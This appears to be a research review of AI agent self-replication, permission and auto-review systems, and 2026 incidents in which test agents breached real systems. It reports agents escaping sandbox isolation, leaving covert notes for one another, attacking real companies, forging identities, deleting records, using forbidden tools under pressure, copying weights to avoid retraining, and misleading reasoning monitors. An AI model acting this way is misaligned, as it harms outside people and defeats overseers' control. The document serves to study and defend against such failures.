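These models are no longer the most capable. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Neither statement includes a replication rate, but both make the weakness of the targets in the May test less reassuring than before.

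Developers now give replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer counts it as a capability that triggers its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier of protections. OpenAI moved replication from its tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer determines whether a model can be released.

### Replication without an instruction

The May test measured what agents can do when told to replicate. There is much less evidence on whether they would try to replicate unasked. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, which covered models released up to October 2025.

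Attempts do occur in settings that give an agent a reason to replicate. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights in 35–80% of trials. The researchers had first trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% in the comparison condition, so the behaviour depended heavily on the scenario the researchers supplied.

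A third type of test gives the agent an ordinary job for which extra copies would be useful. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the agent has to balance the load on a service that runs an AI model. A new scenario adds an automatic process that periodically shuts down parts of the service to free up resources. Starting more copies may be a sensible response, but it becomes a concern if the agent exceeds its resource quota or ignores an instruction not to make more copies. This resembles overeagerness more than escape, and it is probably closer to how an office agent would first produce unwanted copies.

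### Ratings that are out of date

The Loss of Control Threat Matrix bases its capability ratings partly on older evaluations, and the May 2026 test affects three of the five ratings below.

| Technique | Matrix rating | In light of the May 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational Data Exfiltration | Full | Unchanged |
| Model Weight Exfiltration | Partial | Unchanged, since the test involved no well-protected weights |
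| Replication onto Compute | Partial | Too low for simple settings |
| Host Propagation (spreading to more machines) | Partial | Too low for weak targets |
| Recursive Replication (copies that make copies) | Theoretical | Out of date |

Recursive Replication is the clearest case of an outdated entry in the matrix. It lists agents' success at near 0%, but Qwen models have now replicated themselves, both in repeated trials and in the chain of four machines. According to the Host Propagation entry, models struggle to break into other machines on their own, but this is also no longer true for poorly secured machines.

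The matrix accepts laboratory evidence, so all three ratings could now rise to Full. Partial would be more cautious for Recursive Replication, because the researchers supplied both the targets and the GPUs. Neither rating shows how well defended the machines were, which is the most important condition.

### The October 2026 evidence review

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. For each study, three of the researchers separately judged whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the test. The team then labelled the evidence for each property on a scale from highly implausible to highly plausible. The labels describe the quality and direction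 of the evidence and are not probabilities.

Uuk and colleagues labeled autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies of it in their review disagreed. They counted Pan and colleagues' test as weak evidence that models could replicate and the original RepliBench paper as weak evidence that they could not. Both studies were of moderate quality, and under the review's rules they cancel out. The label therefore does not mean that the review found replication unlikely.

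The review also leaves out the May 2026 test, because Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025 and assessed models released up to the middle of that year. The test would address one of their criticisms, which was that neither study showed the whole process from start to finish. If it scored as well as Pan and colleagues' study, there would be two studies on one side and one on the other, and the label would probably move to "Weakly plausible".

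It would probably not go higher, because the same doubts about realism apply. None of the 19 studies earned the top score for holding up outside the test. Uuk and colleagues note that for the most dangerous abilities, responsible researchers may never reach that score. A fully realistic replication test would mean letting an agent attack strangers' servers. Weak evidence may therefore reflect limits on safe testing as well as the limits of the models.

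Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. A success in a test still shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure, or a lack of spontaneous attempts, is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

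### Controls outside the permission scheme

Once a copy is beyond its operator's permission scheme, the controls that remain depend on which kind of copy it is.

A copy of an agent made from its instructions and memory still needs a model. If a provider hosts that model, every step the copy takes goes through the provider, which can monitor the requests and cancel the account or key. OpenAI now monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, wherever the customer's software runs. The case of Anthropic's contractors suggests that cutting off access is easier than noticing the problem. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes after learning of it, according to The Next Web, but the access had been open for weeks and the company learned of it from an outside tip.

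In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, intelligence and digital investigation about how outsiders might detect an AI system beyond human control. They consider traffic to model providers the most reliable place to look, because a few companies run most of the leading models, and they rate monitoring it as moderately feasible. They rate the feasibility of detecting replication across cloud systems as low for outsiders, but high if regulators have access to the providers' data.

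Copied weights can run without the model provider, but they still need GPUs. A company that rents out GPUs can check who its customers are, look for unusual bills and purchases, and investigate model servers that no customer seems to have set up. Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual GPU use among the signs of replication, but warn that both are routine in AI work. An alert for every large transfer would therefore mostly flag ordinary customers.

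Detection may also be too slow. Each replication in the May test took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. A cloud provider would probably need automatic limits, such as a cap on how many GPUs a new account can rent, as well as human investigators.

Most companies that could detect a rogue copy are not looking for one. Bollinger and colleagues recommend formal data-sharing arrangements between infrastructure providers and independent monitors, with funding from outside the AI industry. Nobody has tested these proposals against a real case, because no rogue copy has been confirmed.

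They also argue that stealing weights is becoming less important, since the most capable models increasingly need large amounts of computing power to run. This is plausible for the largest models but less so for small open-weight ones. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single data-centre GPU that rents for one or two dollars an hour, and Air and colleagues expect it to fit on high-end consumer hardware. If the copy ran on a privately owned machine, neither a model provider nor a cloud company would see it, so detection would fall to the machine's owner and whoever runs its network.

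## How well permissions have held in tests and incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how often people and automatic reviewers stop harmful tool calls. The clearest evidence of what can happen without such checks comes from July 2026, when three organisations found that agents they were testing had acted against real people and companies.

### How people handle approval prompts

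Anthropic reported in its first account of auto mode that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's announcement that auto mode would become the default. Most of the commands an agent proposes are safe, so a high rate does not prove that people are careless. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for approval. People seem to read a plan more closely than a single command, perhaps because plans come up less often.

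Anthropic also directly tested how closely people read permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

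The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers approved 800 of the commands that the classifier blocked.

The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a study environment where a bad command could not hurt their own projects, so the owner of a live database would probably be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline, because they were the same throughout. The decline suggests that asking people to approve everything may weaken their review of the few calls that matter.

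Many users avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode.

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of the company's staff similarly let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. A mapping based on a product's default settings would therefore overstate the coverage many people have.

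### Errors by automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer can let a harmful action through or stop a harmless one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Claude Code's classifier first runs a fast filter that flags anything suspicious, then a slower check that reconsiders only what the filter flagged. In Anthropic's first tests, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

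The table gives the published miss rates for people and for both companies' reviewers.

| Reviewer | What it had to catch | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 86.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode, first version | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode, first version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
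| Claude Code auto mode, after improvements | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |

These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the two products. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like sensible problem-solving. The 52 overeager actions are the only ones in the table that agents had attempted in real work. With so few cases, the 17% is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%.

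The 7% comes from a two-week project in which Apollo Research inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version would have caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

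Codex's reviewer checks only a small part of what the agent does. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review, so the sandbox was their only technical protection. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so people faced three interruptions instead of 720.

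Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on requests that users had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% may not all be mistakes, because users sometimes approve dangerous commands. In other tests, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI is fixing these cases but does not expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result for auto mode. In a test of 128 ambiguous requests, 81% of the actions that should have been stopped went through. Many were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The figure therefore measures the whole permission scheme on deliberately hard cases and is not comparable with the classifier's error rates above.

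Prompt injection is the only area where a single test has covered both products. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the comparison may no longer hold.

Without a reviewer, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in Codex's full-access mode, and an average of only 0.09% succeeded in Claude Code's bypassPermissions mode. Codex's sandbox and Auto-review together cut its rate by more than two-thirds. Almost all of Claude's resistance in this test came from the models themselves, so auto mode could add very little.

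### A forbidden tool under pressure

Reviewers matter less if agents rarely try anything they have been told not to do. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models use a tool that their instructions forbid. It has 979 scenarios, each run with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes a model acquiring resources and copying itself. The 281 cybersecurity scenarios draw on ATT&CK's Linux techniques under seven tactics, including Persistence and Privilege Escalation.

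Each scenario gives the agent a job and two tools that could finish it. The instructions name the harmful tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, with an explanation that the fault lies in another system and the agent did nothing wrong. If the agent does not use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. Depending on the kind of pressure, the messages concern a deadline, financial losses, scarce resources, the agent's possible replacement, an offer of more power, or weaker monitoring.

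A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at least once, averaged across the four areas. The researchers also gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name and repeated the test, without changing the tool's function or the warnings.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure and a harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
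| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Models' behaviour without pressure was a poor predictor of their behaviour under pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same score without pressure, but under pressure Gemini used the forbidden tool about six times as often as Claude. In the cybersecurity scenarios, scores under pressure ranged from 14.7% for o3 to 86.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

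The models appeared to understand the rule, since they said no in more than 99% of cases on average when the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the tool. The effect of the name suggests that some models were reacting to alarming words more than to the described consequences. This is a concern for anyone who relies on tool descriptions to restrict what an agent does.

The prohibition was in the instructions, but no software enforced it. A deny rule for the same tool would have reduced every score in the table to zero. PropensityBench is therefore most useful here for measuring how much protection an instruction gives, which was little for most of these models.

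The scores do not measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The benchmark makes an agent choose between failing and using the forbidden tool, whereas a real user could repair the safe tool or drop the task. The harmful tools were also simulated and needed no skill to use. All 12 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

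AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concerns a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, giving them open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35 (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

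In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

No agent broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. They did not need to, since no rule limited what they could do online, and the instructions did not forbid deceiving outsiders. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. The error explains only part of the behaviour, because agents did similar things when they had the correct instructions.

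### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents broke into it while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The agents worked on isolated machines with no direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend agents on separate tasks to communicate. They could install software through an internal package service using a shared credential. In May, agents in training runs began using this credential to leave one another notes. According to OpenAI's technical report, they did this without exploiting any flaw.

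The agents had to exploit flaws to reach the internet, including some previously unknown ones in the package service. In July, agents then used login details found online and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems in search of answers to the test. They ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

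OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI did not link the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July.

Difficult tasks seem to have been an important cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These 22% made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Some agents recognised that the group was attacking real systems and refused to take part. Others dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead, as if that agent had the authority to approve the attacks.

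### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs, and a later search found a fourth. The four incidents involved seven runs of tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude could attack.

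In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic (2026) later added that the model had deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so it was available. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

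Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July, it called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models said they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. For example, Mythos 5 kept attacking in most reruns with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

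A reviewer that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by it. One such monitor at Anthropic would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. Auto mode's classifier isn't shown the agent's explanations, so they can't mislead it this way. In retrospective tests, it would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

### The three cases compared

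The matches to ATT&CK tactics in this table are illustrative. Three of the tactics appear here for the first time: Resource Development (preparing accounts or other means for an attack), Credential Access (stealing passwords and keys), and Impact (damaging or disrupting systems or data).

| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the agents had | Open internet, granted on purpose | A shell, other tools and an internal package service | Open internet, left on by mistake |
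| Intended limit | The simulated network | No internet access and no contact between separate tasks | A simulation with no internet access |
| Tactics reached | Resource Development, with an attempt at Initial Access | Initial Access, Credential Access, Privilege Escalation, Persistence, Lateral Movement, Exfiltration | Resource Development, Initial Access, Credential Access, Exfiltration, Impact |
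| State of the permission rule | Absent | Present, but agents broke through it | Assumed to exist, but absent |

In two of the three cases, the agents reached the internet without having to get past a technical limit. In the third, the OpenAI case, they broke the isolation and went furthest, moving through several organisations' systems.

### Access wider than the task needed

The main weakness in these cases was arguably ordinary excess access, which security teams have known how to limit for decades. McKerchar (2026) takes a similar view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary published by the security company Sophos. He calls the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents.

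AISI's case supports this best. The agents needed to download tools, but their internet access also let them open accounts, send files to strangers and propose changes to other people's software. An allowlist of download sites would probably have prevented most of the 19 actions without making the challenge impossible. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations. It now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run.

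In Anthropic's case, nobody had decided to grant the access. The policy was least privilege, but no one had checked that it was applied on the machines. The false statement in the prompt may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic acknowledged in July that Claude might have behaved differently if it had been told in the prompt that it had internet access. The practical remedy is to test what the agent can reach from inside its environment.

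The OpenAI case is harder to classify. Some of the access was clearly excessive, since agents that only needed to install packages could also write to a service they all shared. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, fixed the known flaws and restricted what agents could ask the package service to do. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave notes and another route to the internet.

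The argument about excess access is useful only where someone could have noticed the excess beforehand. Someone could have noticed the credential that allowed writing, but not the unknown flaws. Supporters of the argument could reply that the package service also had too much access, because it could contact the internet and the agents could reach it. OpenAI did eventually cut the research environment off from the service. But almost any break-in looks like excess access in hindsight, since the intruder must have been able to reach something that led further.

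A mapping of tools to tactics could have helped with part of this. "Install a package" looks harmless unless the reviewer also lists what the service behind it can write to and connect to. That list would have shown that a single failure in one service could give every agent a route outside, though it would not have revealed the flaws themselves.

OpenAI concludes that operators need several independent controls for each risk, because a capable group of agents may defeat any one of them. The incident offers some evidence for this. When one agent gained control of the machine around its sandbox, a separate network control still blocked its attempt to reach the internet. The agent got past that control only by going through the package service, which both layers had left open.

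### Cyber tests and ordinary use

In all three cases, testers had told the agents to attack something and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. A company whose agent repairs sales reports might reasonably doubt that these cases are very relevant to its own risks.

The developers' follow-up experiments support this doubt. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each incident record that OpenAI tested. Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to behave as it did in the company's own incidents when nobody has told it to carry out an attack, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

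Retrospective checks like these show that a reviewer would have objected to an action, but not what the agent would have done next, which matters here because these agents were unusually persistent. The early notes also went through a service that the agents had permission to use, so they might never have reached Auto-review.

Newer models do better but still sometimes exceed their limits. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits, much like the PropensityBench tests in which the safe tool is broken. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Each time, the two newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better with real systems.

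Some of the behaviour at OpenAI began in tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open without the internet. It tried to break into the package service to get the files. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left the first note asking others for help. A third agent had to set a particular update time on a social media post. When it found no button to do so, it took full control of its machine and changed the time from there.

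These training runs show that an agent doing a routine job can start behaving like an intruder when a file is missing. An office agent will often encounter missing files, even if nobody asks it to attack anything. The runs lacked the safeguards that customers get, so they do not show how often a deployed agent would behave this way.

Anthropic has also published some evidence from ordinary use, drawn from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Among sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions are probably far lower. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode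 may have been doing different kinds of work.

Auto mode blocked three actions inside Anthropic that are closer to what most companies would face. In one, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, an agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand running units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed other people's training jobs.

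In the third case, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier flagged this as far more access than the user had requested. If the agent's own account could have assigned only read-only roles, the mistake would have been harmless even without a classifier.
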